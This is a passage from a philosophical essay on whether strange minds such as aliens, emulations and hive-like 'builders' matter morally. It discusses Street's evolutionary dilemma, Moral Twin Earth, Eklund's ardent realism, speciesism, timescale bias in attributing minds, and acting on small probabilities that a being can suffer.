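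Disagreement may matter most for a realist. Suppose an observer thinks humans have a 70% chance of being right about whether individual lives matter for their own sake. She then learns that the bees, who thought about the question independently, disagree. If the bees are also right 70% of the time on questions like this, her confidence in the human answer should fall to 50%. If they are right 90% of the time, it should fall to about 21%, and if they do no better than chance, it should stay at 70%. But she can't check how often either species is right, because she has no independent source of correct answers.

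It matters who disagrees. The bees are outsiders to the city, so their opinion doesn't change what the city contains. But if the emulations say that their own society isn't empty, their protest is evidence that somebody there has beliefs and values, even if they are bad at moral philosophy. On the agency standard, a sincere protest would immediately refute the claim that the society is empty. If only conscious beings matter, an observer would still have to ask whether the protesters were conscious.

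### Street's dilemma

A standard that covers every mind is of little use to an observer who can't find out what it is. Street argues that evolution leaves realists without a good explanation of how humans could have found out. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection has had a huge influence on what humans value.
2. If truths about value are independent of all our attitudes, then either selection had nothing to do with those truths or it led our ancestors towards them.
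3. If it had nothing to do with them, our values are probably mostly wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. The claim that it led our ancestors towards them is poor science, because there is a better explanation of why we have our values.
5. So we should give up the belief that truths about value are independent of all our attitudes.

To support the first step, Street compares what people value with what they might have valued. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to protect their children and return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that kindness deserves punishment, and creatures that valued danger and hated their young would soon have died out. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed or fed them. She thinks natural selection worked mainly on basic feelings like these, which later influenced people's considered judgements. If humans had evolved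 more like social insects, they might have valued their own survival only for its usefulness to the community.

Street compares the situation in the third step with trying to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. One might object that people can correct their course by thinking carefully about their values. She replies that they can assess some values only by relying on other values. If selection pushed nearly all of these in the wrong direction, people would be judging distorted values by other distorted values.

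For the fourth step, Street asks why people think they should care for their children. She thinks it is enough to say that parents who believed this tended to look after their children, and so left more descendants. A realist might say instead that the belief is true and that knowing it helped our ancestors survive, but Street's explanation works whether or not it is true. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. And knowing a truth isn't always useful. Most animals do well without detecting the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, and an organ for detecting them would only use up energy.

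Street admits that her evolutionary story is partly speculative. But if she is right about the first four steps, someone who remains a realist has little reason to trust the standard by which they call the builders empty, and equally little reason to call the builders valuable. Appealing to the bees' values wouldn't help, because selection would have influenced those too. The 70% figures in the earlier example would be unsupported guesses.

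If moral realism is true, some judgements that a mind does not matter are mistaken even if every human accepts them, but humans may be unable to tell which ones.

### Whether advanced reasoners would agree

Some realists argue that evolution led us towards moral truth. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that this view is more plausible than most philosophers assume and that the three main objections to it fail.

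Erik Wielenberg doubts that the strange moralities in Street's examples could evolve. According to IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?*, he thinks that a species with a morality may need an evolutionary history quite unlike that of lions or bonobos. Human children take years to grow up and need care from several adults, which he thinks helped create our moral outlook. He finds social insects so different from us that it is hard to say whether the laws of nature would allow Street's version of them. His doubt is reasonable, but engineers might still be able to build a mind with the hive's values. Also, if every moral species needs a long childhood, that shared history might explain why their moralities were alike, whether or not any of them was true.

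De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) give a bolder reply in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, while conceding most of Street's case. They start from a problem that troubled Sidgwick. He thought reason seemed to support both looking after oneself and promoting everyone's good impartially, and he couldn't find a way to choose between them. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, says this kept Sidgwick from concluding that utilitarianism was the only rational answer. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution gives us a way to choose. Because natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, they think we should distrust the belief that we ought to do so. Selection can't easily account for anyone accepting that a distant stranger's good is just as important, so they think people can grasp this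 principle through reason.

If morality is objective, one might expect advanced reasoners elsewhere to discover moral truths, much as they would discover the same prime numbers. Sidgwick's remark about the superior bee suggests something similar. So does Parfit's hypothesis, quoted by Street, that natural selection might have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On this view, if the bees thought for long enough, they would realise that the people in the city matter.

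Kahane (2014) argues that the appeal to evolution is self-defeating. Impartial benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good, which they can't do without knowing what is good or bad for someone. Evolution could easily explain the conviction that suffering is bad, since animals that didn't mind injuries would have died young. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, people have to give up this conviction along with their partiality. But if they can defend the conviction, they may be able to defend partiality in the same way.

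This is a serious objection to using convergence against a claim of emptiness. Two species could agree that everyone's good counts equally and still disagree about which beings have a good. The bees might sincerely say that they are impartial among all hives, and that a single human no more has a good of her own than a single brain cell does.

Agreement among reasoners would also be weak evidence if they all had the same bias. Species that live in groups, for example, may all evolve rules about cooperation because groups without such rules collapse. Agreement among minds with very different origins would be stronger evidence, but those may be the minds an observer is least able to interpret.

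### The badness of pain

Many realists think pain is their best example, because it seems bad whatever anyone's values are. Street disagrees, although she accepts that pain is bad for the one who feels it. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. She suggests that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feels some urge to lessen or escape it. In that case, its badness depends partly on the creature's own attitude. Realists who reject this definition have to allow that a patient could have a pain and thoroughly enjoy it, and it is hard to see why this patient would have any reason to make it stop.

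A realist can reply that he meant pain is bad regardless of what people *judge* about it, not regardless of how the sufferer feels about it. If this is all he means, he and Street agree on much of what an observer needs to know about unlike minds. The screaming copy's agony was bad for the copy, even if all its colleagues were indifferent and no human ever heard of it.

They may still disagree about whether the agony gives anyone else a reason to help. For a constructivist like the one Street describes, a human's reasons depend on her own values, so the alien's attitudes give her a reason only if her values connect her to the alien. Most people's values probably do. Someone who cares about agony as such, not only human agony, has a reason to care about the copy even before she knows it exists.

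### When two societies use the same word

Some realists try to make moral knowledge less mysterious by identifying moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about happiness. They must then explain why the word "right" refers to one natural property and not another. According to the blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a realist might say that "right" refers to whatever property regulates our practice of praise and blame. If we generally praise acts that maximise happiness, then "right" means maximising happiness. *Troubles on moral twin earth* (Horgan and Timmons, 1992) is a well-known source of an objection to this kind of realism.

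Imagine a planet much like ours where people also use the word "right" for acts they praise, but a different property regulates what they praise. On the realist's theory, their word refers to that other property. When we say that an act is right and they say that it isn't, both statements may be true because they are about different properties. Yet most readers feel that the two planets disagree about morality. If they do, the theory must be wrong about what "right" means.

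In the hive's case, suppose that the human word "worthless" applies to a society in which no one has a life that can go well, while the bees' word applies to a society in which nothing serves a hive. When the humans say that the city isn't worthless and the bees say that it is, both statements are true. If a human insists that the hive is wrong because the city *really* isn't worthless, "really" only adds emphasis to her claim, and the bees could add it to theirs too.

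Street describes a version of this view on which our actual attitudes fix what our word "good" refers to, even when we talk about worlds where we would have had different attitudes. We could then truly say that happiness would be good even if nobody had ever valued it. But other creatures' attitudes could fix what their word "good" refers to in the same way, and the two groups would be talking past each other. Street doesn't count this as genuine realism, because no standard independent of both groups determines who is right.

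A realist can avoid this result by insisting that both words refer to the same property, so that at least one group is wrong about it. Then the verdict on the city can be objectively true or false, and a human verdict would apply to the hive as well. But this reopens the question of how anyone could know. Humans might have been using their moral words to track the wrong thing for centuries, so they may have no good reason to believe their verdict. If the words instead refer to whatever each society tracks, humans can easily be right, but only about their own notion of worth.

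According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection ruins every version of naturalist realism it applies to. Some defenders reply that the story leaves out too many details, and that once someone supplies those details, it is no longer obvious that the two planets disagree. This may be true of some versions of the story, but the bees can state their view in some detail, and it still seems to conflict with ours about whether the people in the city matter.

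### Two sets of objective truths

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a related problem that also affects realists who don't identify moral facts with natural ones. McPherson's review of the book explains it with a "Bad Guy", whom we tell that he ought not to have done something. His community has a different concept that plays the same role in his life as "ought" does in ours, settling what he does and whom he blames. He answers, correctly, that he did what he ought to have done in his community's sense. He can answer every other criticism we make in the same way, and just as accurately. If we say that he had a good reason not to do it, he can say that he had a good reason to do it, in their sense.

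In the same way, the builders' society might be worthless but not "hive-worthless", a word with the same role in the hive's decisions as "worthless" has in ours. Both claims could be objectively true. In Eklund's words, the two communities would be "tracking different truths". Humans might see no reason to protect the structures around the star, while the bees would see a "hive-reason" to protect them, and neither would be mistaken.

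Eklund calls a person a mere realist if she believes only that some moral claims are objectively true. The bees pose no problem for her. An "ardent" realist also believes that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others, which is probably what many people mean when they call a society *really* worthless. The ardent realist has to explain what makes one set of concepts privileged. If he says that it is the set we ought to use, the bees can reply that theirs is the set one hive-ought to use. If he names a purely descriptive feature, such as simplicity, he has changed the subject, because one can still ask whether to be guided by the simpler concepts.

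This problem is still open. One proposed solution is that any concept with the role of "ought" must refer to the same property, so the bees' "ought" couldn't refer to a different one. Eklund thinks it is mysterious how a concept's role in guiding action could fix what it refers to. Even if it did, the bees might have a system of concepts in which no single concept matched one of ours, and we could still wonder which system to use. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this solution would not secure ardent realism, and that the ardent realist can answer the challenge without it. In his review of Eklund's book, McPherson complains that Eklund dismisses another answer, the appeal to normative properties, in a single paragraph.

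Expressivism doesn't obviously solve this problem either. The philosopher Camil Golub suggests that we could use ordinary moral arguments to show that our claims are true and the other community's are false. Eklund asks what would make ours true and theirs false. If the answer is that the world is that way, a realist could have said the same. If our method of inquiry makes our claims true, their method might make their claims true too.

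Eklund suspects that there may be no further fact about which concepts to use. Some philosophers think the question is then a practical one, which people answer by deciding what to do rather than by discovering something. If so, humans could decide to act on their own notion of worth, but they couldn't claim that the builders had failed to meet a standard that was objectively the right one.

How much this matters depends on how often the two sets of concepts conflict. If the humans and the bees agreed that agony is a reason to stop what one is doing, and disagreed only about whether hobbies are worthwhile, they could settle most practical questions without deciding whose concepts were privileged.

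### How an anti-realist can be wrong

An anti-realist who says that a society is "empty by our standards" can still be wrong. Suppose her standard is that a society matters if anyone in it can suffer. Greenberg imagines a culture in which it is morally wrong to show any sign of pain. The anti-realist might watch its people for years, see no tears or flinching, and declare that nobody there could suffer. Her claim would be false by her own standard, even though she had applied it sincerely.

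She can also be wrong about what her standards are. Suppose she calls the emulations' society empty because nobody in it plays or makes art. A friend asks whether she would say the same about a monastery where the monks did nothing but pray and copy manuscripts. She wouldn't, so by her own standards a lack of play and art doesn't make a society empty. If she would drop her verdict on the emulations after thinking about the monks, a constructivist can say that it was false all along. An expressivist can say that she should give it up, and that anyone who still held it would be wrong.

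Suppose instead that she knows all the facts, has thought about every example, and still cares only about humans. The expressivist can condemn her attitude but has no neutral proof that would force her to change it. On Street's constructivism, she may have no reason to care about anyone else, and a relativist may have to say that her verdict is true for her. A realist can say that she is mistaken. This is an advantage for people who think the emulations would matter even if no human could care about them. But the realist may be no better at changing her mind, since she too can claim that her own standard is objectively correct.

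Most people who describe societies unlike their own as empty haven't learned all the facts, and many already think animal suffering matters, even though animals' minds differ considerably from human minds.

### Whether the argument from lack of understanding needs realism

According to the argument from lack of understanding, an observer must rule out every feature that could make a society matter before judging that it doesn't. These features needn't matter independently of human attitudes. An anti-realist can take them to be the features that matter by her own considered standards, and she will need the same evidence about whether the society has them.

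Suppose someone is 90% sure that nothing in a society is conscious, and 80% sure that only conscious beings can matter. Suppose also that the society certainly contains unconscious agents who would matter if consciousness weren't required. If the two questions are independent, she should be 72% sure that no one in the society matters. The calculation is the same whether she interprets the 80% as a realist would, as the probability that the standard is correct, or as a constructivist would, as the probability that her standard would survive reflection.

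The argument fails on one crude form of subjectivism. If "this society is empty" meant only "I don't care about anything in it at the moment", a person could know it was true by examining her feelings, without knowing anything about the society. But then she couldn't be wrong about an animal she thought was a toy, or a newborn baby she thought felt nothing. Hardly anyone uses moral words this way, and the expressivists' reply shows that anti-realists don't have to accept this view.

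If moral realism is true, even an observer with all the facts and perfectly consistent values might have the wrong moral standard. If Street is right, the observer may have no way to estimate how likely that is. Someone who thinks morality depends on human reflection doesn't have this worry.

But reflection may require understanding. James changed his opinion of the clearings in North Carolina only when his driver told him what they meant to the settlers. A person's considered standards may likewise depend on what she would think once she appreciated other ways of living. If nobody can tell her what the builders value, or whether they value anything, she can't take their point of view into account. A constructivist observer would then be uncertain about the standard as well as the facts, because she couldn't be sure how she would judge the builders if she understood them.

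## Whether unfamiliarity is a reason to count a mind for less

An observer who can't tell whether the builders matter might compromise by giving them less weight than humans because they are so strange, without calling their society empty. But if the weight is low enough, almost any human convenience will come before the builders' lives, which has almost the same effect as calling their society empty. Whether the lower weight is justified depends on what she is discounting them for.

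### Two discounts

She might count a being for less because it may not be a moral patient, which is a probability discount. Or she might count its welfare for less even if it is a moral patient, which is a weight discount. The being's expected weight combines the two:

expected weight = chance of being a moral patient × weight if it is one

Suppose a thousand strange beings are in danger, and each has as much to lose as a human would. An observer gives each a 40% chance of being a moral patient, and thinks a patient's welfare counts fully whatever the patient is like. The thousand then count as much as 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 beings who are certain to be moral patients. If she can save either the strange beings or 300 humans, and wants to do the most good on average, she should save the strange beings. But if she also halves their weight because they are strange, they count as only 200, and she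 should save the humans.

The halving changes who lives, so she needs a separate reason for it. If her reason is that beings so unlike us may not feel anything, she is counting the same doubt twice, because she already used it to go from 100% to 40%. To check, she can imagine learning for certain that all thousand are moral patients. If she would then count them as a thousand, the halving only repeated her earlier doubt. If she would still count them as five hundred, she is giving each of them less weight even without that doubt, and has to explain why.

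She might prefer the humans because she doesn't like to gamble. If the thousand beings are all alike, probably either all of them are moral patients or none are, so there is a 60% chance that she would rescue nobody who matters. But then she should also choose saving 300 humans for certain over a drug with a 40% chance of saving a thousand. If she would gamble on the drug but not on the strange beings, her dislike of gambling doesn't explain the difference.

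Strange beings might also have less to lose than humans. Muehlhauser separates the question of who is a moral patient from that of how much weight each patient has, and suggests that the intensity of a being's experiences might affect its weight. He imagines a donor who could spend the same money on dramatically improving the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. He leaves the weights open, but suppose the donor gives trout a 70% chance of being patients and a hundredth of a human's weight, and gives pigs a 90% chance and a tenth of a human's weight. The trout then count as 70 humans and the pigs as 90, so she should help the 100 humans. If she doubled the weight of the trout, they would count as 140 humans and she should help them instead.

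A weight discount, as used here, would count a trout's pain for less even if it were just as bad for the trout as a human's pain is for the human. A trout might instead count for a hundredth as much as a human only because its pain is less intense, just as a rabbit might lose less than a human by dying, but neither difference is a weight discount in this sense.

### Not knowing how much a mind counts

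Someone who has no idea how much the builders' welfare counts can't assume it counts for less than a human's, because it might count for more. Suppose she thinks a builder is equally likely to count for half as much as a human or twice as much. On average, a builder then counts as 1.25 humans. But if she measures in builders instead, a human is equally likely to count for twice as much or half as much, and on average a human counts as 1.25 builders. The result depends on which species she uses as the unit, so her ignorance alone doesn't justify discounting either one.

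Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, argues that people who already extend moral concern to cows, octopuses and shrimp could hardly exclude advanced aliens without resorting to "planetism". He allows that humans might produce more moral value than other species from the same amount of energy, which would be a less arbitrary reason to favour humans. But he thinks that even after discovering alien life we would have too little data to expect humans to be far from average. This is a reasonable starting assumption, although nobody has yet observed any of the alien species that the average would include.

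How bad human extinction would be depends partly on whether aliens matter as much as we do. Tabarrok thinks most arguments for giving priority to preventing human extinction assume that the universe would be morally empty without us. He thinks much less would be lost if aliens matter and would settle the space we left. One commenter replied that humanity could create so much value in our own solar system that its extinction would still be a far greater loss than the deaths of most people alive today. A person could also want humanity to survive out of attachment to it, without claiming that aliens are worth less.

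Perhaps nobody can compare a builder's welfare with a human's, but then nobody can give it less weight either. According to Lee, the philosopher Kieran Setiya argues against such comparisons on the grounds that what is good or bad for a being varies from one subject to another. But to claim that an alien's pain counts for half as much as an equal human pain, one needs to know what an equal pain would be. Lee points out that even speciesists need the idea of equal interests to state their view.

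### Speciesism

Speciesism here means the view that human interests count for more than the equal interests of other animals. Singer's principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests rules this out. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, gives the example of Hugh, who enjoys listening to Chopin, and Pete, a pig who enjoys wallowing in mud. Suppose listening to Chopin is as good for Hugh as wallowing is for Pete. On Singer's principle, their interests should then count equally. A speciesist can agree that the two interests are equal and still give more weight to Hugh's because he is human.

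Kagan (2016) writes in *What's wrong with speciesism?* that he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling but came to doubt it. Jaquet explains that Kagan's objection depends on what "like" means in Singer's principle that like interests count equally. If like interests are similar in every morally relevant way, hardly anyone will reject the principle. But to apply it to pigs, Singer has to assume that species isn't morally relevant, which is what he was trying to prove. If like interests are those that make an equal difference to welfare, the principle seems to have exceptions. Kagan imagines two equally miserable prisoners, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people would say the innocent prisoner's misery matters more.

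Singer replied that he meant equal differences to welfare, and that his principle allows punishment because punishment deters crime. Jaquet thinks this doesn't answer Kagan, whose example is about how much the guilty prisoner's misery matters, not whether to lock him up. Jaquet adds that many people give extra weight to those who are worse off, and that nearly everyone thinks parents should favour their own children.

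Kagan's example of prisoners gives the observer little reason to count the builders for less. A criminal may deserve to suffer, but nobody deserves to suffer for being strange. Giving extra weight to the worse off would even favour strange beings whose lives were going badly. Someone who rejects Singer's principle because of these exceptions still has to explain why strangeness is also an exception.

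Jaquet proposes a different argument, that speciesism is wrong because species is a merely biological property. Other merely biological properties, such as skin colour, don't affect how much consideration we owe to someone's interests. He quotes James Rachels's discussion of a science fiction story about a teacher from Mars. The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and cares about the same things, but his students on Earth mistreat him because he has a different kind of body.

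The Martian is an easy case, because only his body is unlike a human's. The builders may also think and feel in ways no human does, and these differences are not merely biological. So a person could agree with Jaquet about the Martian and still give less weight to the builders, but she would have to name the psychological difference that makes them count for less. Calling them strange only describes how they compare with her, and she is equally strange to them.

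Strangeness might still be a rough guide to something that does matter, such as how likely a being is to be conscious. Jaquet says something similar about age. The law uses bodily age to decide who may vote because it is a good guide to mental maturity. He thinks a twenty-year-old whose mind was moved into a ten-year-old's body should still be allowed to vote. Similarly, once an observer has estimated how likely a being is to be conscious, she no longer needs to consider how strange it is.

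Kagan doubts that most people are speciesists. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a blog post about one of his lectures, gives the example of Superman, who belongs to another species, though no one thinks he matters less because of it. Kagan suggests that people respond to a psychological difference instead, giving extra weight to persons, meaning rational and self-conscious beings, and to beings who could have been persons. The second group would include a human whose brain injury at birth prevented her from ever becoming rational. He calls this view modal personism, and isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend it. Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), compares it to a view that natural law ethicists commonly defend and that already has many critics.

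Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, reports that Kagan has since defended the view that a harm is morally worse when a typical human suffers it than when a lower animal suffers an equally severe one. This is a weight discount in the sense used here. Lloyd doubts that Kagan's thought experiments support this view.

Even if Kagan is right, his view gives less weight to simpler minds, not to unfamiliar ones. The emulations that care only for work are rational and self-conscious, and the reasoners who feel nothing good or bad presumably are too, so on his view they would count as much as humans if they are moral patients. A dog would count for less, though it is much more familiar. To discount the builders, an observer would have to show that they are not persons and could not have been, which would be hard if she can't interpret them. And if greater mental powers give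 a being more weight, beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above a dog's might count for more than we do.

Setiya (2019), in *Humanism*, argues that being human matters morally in itself. He holds that we have reason to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. His view has the advantage of respecting the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, who might count for less if moral weight depended on rationality. But his claim is about what we have reason to do, and it could be true even if an animal's welfare were worth no less than ours.

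Jaquet makes a similar distinction about families. If Jill is Jim's daughter, he owes her interests special consideration, but her interests don't matter more in themselves than other people's. One could say the same about species. Humans might owe each other special consideration even if they have no higher moral status than other beings. Jaquet reports that philosophers call this "indexical speciesism". It would let humans favour humans without treating other beings' interests as less important in themselves.

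### Siding with humans

Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. On his view, people can favour humans without believing that humans matter more to the universe. Humans are more important "to us", which he finds hardly surprising.

Critics of speciesism compare favouring humans to racism, but Williams thinks the two have different structures. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought it was enough to mention someone's race. They made up further false claims, such as that black people were less intelligent. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send help without needing to know anything else about them. Williams says this doesn't rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice, because a critic could say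 the prejudice is so deep that nobody can even give reasons for it.

Williams thinks the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because no other animal on Earth can argue with us about how we should live together. Intelligent aliens could join that argument. He imagines visitors whose faces seem to seethe with worms, but who turn out to be kind and want to live rather closely with us. A philosopher might say that their kindness matters morally and their appearance doesn't. Williams asks what we should think if they also set out, peacefully, to make the world more disgusting.

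In another of Williams's cases, the aliens look fairly pleasant and are extremely benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies for longer than we have, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes conflict. So they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, who agree to this, and resisters, who organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He says the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea, loyalty to one's species. He thinks we already use this idea when we give special consideration to human beings, but seldom have to state it because no other species can make the same appeal for itself.

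Loyalty may justify the resisters, but it doesn't show that the aliens matter less. If Williams is right that there is no cosmic standpoint, it makes no sense to say that either species matters more in absolute terms. The aliens could be loyal to their own species for the same reason. Two parents can each save their own child from a fire without believing that the other's child is worth less.

The difference is clearer in a case with no humans to save. Suppose an observer can save either ten builders or ten members of another alien species that seems less strange to her. Loyalty to humans gives her no reason to prefer either group. If she thinks the builders count for less because they are strange, she should save the others. So anyone who counts the builders for less here needs a reason other than loyalty.

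Loyalty also depends on who belongs to a group, not on who is familiar. A dog may be more familiar to its owner than a person from a remote society, but species loyalty would favour the person. It is less clear whether species loyalty would include the emulations, which descend from human minds but have no human bodies. If it did, we would have a reason to favour some very strange beings.

Loyalty is separate from doubt about consciousness, so someone can combine it with a probability discount without counting the same thing twice. Suppose the observer may give each human three times the usual weight out of loyalty. She may then save 300 humans over the thousand strange beings, because loyalty raises the humans' weight from 300 to 900, while the strange beings still count as 400. But she can't ignore the strange beings, and should save them over 100 humans, who count as 300.

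Most people also think loyalty has limits. A mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, but she may not take a kidney from the stranger's child by force. An astronaut might rescue her crew before the builders, but this doesn't entitle her to dismantle their structures for spare parts. Williams wouldn't use loyalty to excuse cruelty either. He says humans have reasons to extend their sympathies to other animals, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies, though he thinks their general theory is mistaken.

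Williams ends with a harder version of the story, in which the benevolent aliens decide that nobody can reform us and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. He suspects that people who reject all loyalty to their own species might have to agree, since they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left then is "Which side are you on?"

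This is a good objection to the view that people should always do what is impartially best. But someone can side with the humans and still believe the aliens count fully. People can defend themselves against an attacker without thinking the attacker's life is worth less than theirs. Counting everyone equally also doesn't mean that humans should agree to die, because human lives count too.

### How strangeness affects judgements about minds

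Besides giving reasons to count unfamiliar minds for less, people may do so without noticing. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) studied one kind of unfamiliarity, speed of movement, in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*. They suspected that people would see less of a mind in anything that moved much faster or slower than a human.

Morewedge and colleagues first asked 240 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate living things and objects by marking a line 115 millimetres long. One end meant that the thing did not appear to have a mind, and the other that it definitely did. Humans scored 108 on average, Venus flytraps 32 and rocks 6. Participants also rated how fast each thing moved. The further its speed was from a human's, the less mind they tended to attribute to it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups. Rocks and plants would produce some of this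 pattern, since they hardly move and most people think they have no minds. But a similar pattern appeared when the researchers looked only at animals.

People already have opinions about sloths and wolves, so the researchers next used unfamiliar things. They showed 63 undergraduates nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures, such as a plastic Godzilla. Each person saw three films at roughly the speed of human movement, three in slow motion and three sped up. Participants rated how conscious and intelligent the figures seemed, how much they seemed to think, and how intentional their behaviour was. They rated the figures as having more of a mind at the human speed.

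One weakness is that the films also differed in length. The fast films averaged 3 seconds, the medium ones 26 and the slow ones 88. Three seconds may not be long enough to notice signs of thought, though this can't explain why people saw less of a mind in the slow films. In another experiment, the researchers used an animated purple blob and changed the speed of the people in the background, so that the blob seemed to move faster or slower by comparison. They report that the bias appeared there too, so it may depend on speed relative to humans.

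In a later study, *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) suggest another explanation. They showed people videos of pedestrians walking at slow, average and fast speeds, and concluded that viewers may have had a more positive impression of people who walked at a normal speed, rather than seeing more of a mind in them. If so, an observer might judge a slow alien less favorably in many ways, including how much of a mind it has.

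Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias may exist because it is useful, since there is little point in working out the intentions of something too fast to escape or slow enough for anyone to avoid. This would explain why people attribute minds as they do, but it would not give anyone a reason to trust those judgments about aliens. An alien builder that took a century to finish a gesture might be thinking the whole time. Tomasik's emulation, whose breaks last seconds, might look to a human observer like a blur of electrical activity.

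A biased judgement can still be correct. The participants gave rocks the lowest rating for mind, and hardly anyone thinks they were wrong. But bias makes a judgement weaker evidence, just as a negative test result is weaker evidence when the test misses many cases. If people tend to say that slow things have no minds whether or not that is true, hearing someone say it about a builder should barely lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the builder has a mind.

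These experiments test whether people see a mind, so they mainly concern the probability discount. They don't show how much weight people would give a strange being once they were sure it could suffer. But they give the observer a reason to check where her 40% came from. If it came partly from a gut feeling about beings that move oddly, strangeness may already have lowered her estimate too much, and halving the weight as well would make the error worse.

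Jaquet also thinks that speciesism has distorted our intuitions about how much animals count, and that Kagan shouldn't rely on the common intuition that humans count for more. This objection works only if Jaquet has already shown in some other way that speciesism is wrong. Otherwise, Kagan could say that the intuition is common because it is true.

### Acting on a small chance

An observer who no longer discounts minds without justification must still decide how to treat beings that may or may not matter. One policy is to count each being in proportion to its chance of mattering, as long as that chance is more than negligible. People already act this way about other risks. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance that the shape in the road is a child will brake, and we would think very badly of her if she drove on because it probably wasn't one.

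The obvious problem is that tiny probabilities can dominate. Muehlhauser tests his moral intuitions on cases that include a short computer program that continuously increases a variable called "my_pain". Almost nobody thinks such a program suffers, but someone might give it a one-in-a-billion chance. A trillion running copies would then count as much as a thousand beings certain to suffer, and people might have to let hundreds of humans die to switch them off.

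Ignoring all chances below some cutoff, such as one in 10,000, would let a small difference in evidence make a strangely large moral difference. A trillion beings with a one-in-9,000 chance of mattering would count as about 111 million patients, while a trillion with a one-in-11,000 chance would count as none, even though the expected number of patients among them is about 91 million.

A better reply is that nobody has good grounds for the one-in-a-billion figure. The name of a variable isn't evidence of pain, since a programmer could change it without changing what the program does. If the right figure is one in a billion billion, the trillion copies together count as a millionth of one patient. A conclusion that depends entirely on a number someone chose because it sounded small deserves about as much trust as the number. Muehlhauser says it is unclear how anyone should act even on his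 much larger probabilities for animals.

A precautionary approach relies less on exact figures. The observer asks whether there is enough evidence to take seriously the possibility that a being can suffer. If there is, she looks for precautions in proportion to the possible harm and to the burden they would impose. The builders might qualify if their structures repaired themselves and reacted flexibly to damage, while the program wouldn't. This approach still needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, but people can examine and argue about that evidence. A being just above the threshold may be owed only something small, such as a study of whether it feels anything.

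Suppose breaking a piece off a structure gives researchers a benefit of 1 unit, but would do 20 units of harm if it caused agony. If the chance of agony is 10%, the expected harm is 2 units, so they should stop. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is 0.2 units, and on these figures they could go ahead. They might still wait if they could soon find out more, because they can break off a piece next year but can't undo the agony.

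Misplaced concern can also do harm, so concern isn't always the safe option. Money spent protecting beings that feel nothing can't be spent on a hospital. The danger is greatest with consciousness mimics, which could draw help away from beings that need it. Suppose the observer can save either 100 humans or a thousand builders who each have a 5% chance of mattering, and everyone has the same amount at stake. She should save the humans, because the builders count only as much as 50 beings certain to matter. She would be right even if it later turned out that the builders could suffer.

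Williams has a deeper worry about counting all suffering impartially. Some utilitarians think we should try to guide our actions by what an ideal observer would see if they took on the suffering of every creature equally. Williams says that taking on all that suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and we would want to annihilate the planet to make it stop. He also thinks there is something crazy about the idea that we should police nature to stop animals from hurting each other.

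He is probably right that nobody could feel everyone's pain and stay sane, and trying to feel the pain of beings that may not exist would be worse. But people can take account of suffering without feeling it, just as they can judge torture terrible without having been tortured. An observer who doesn't know what a builder feels, or whether it feels anything, can still choose a mining site a little further from the structures.
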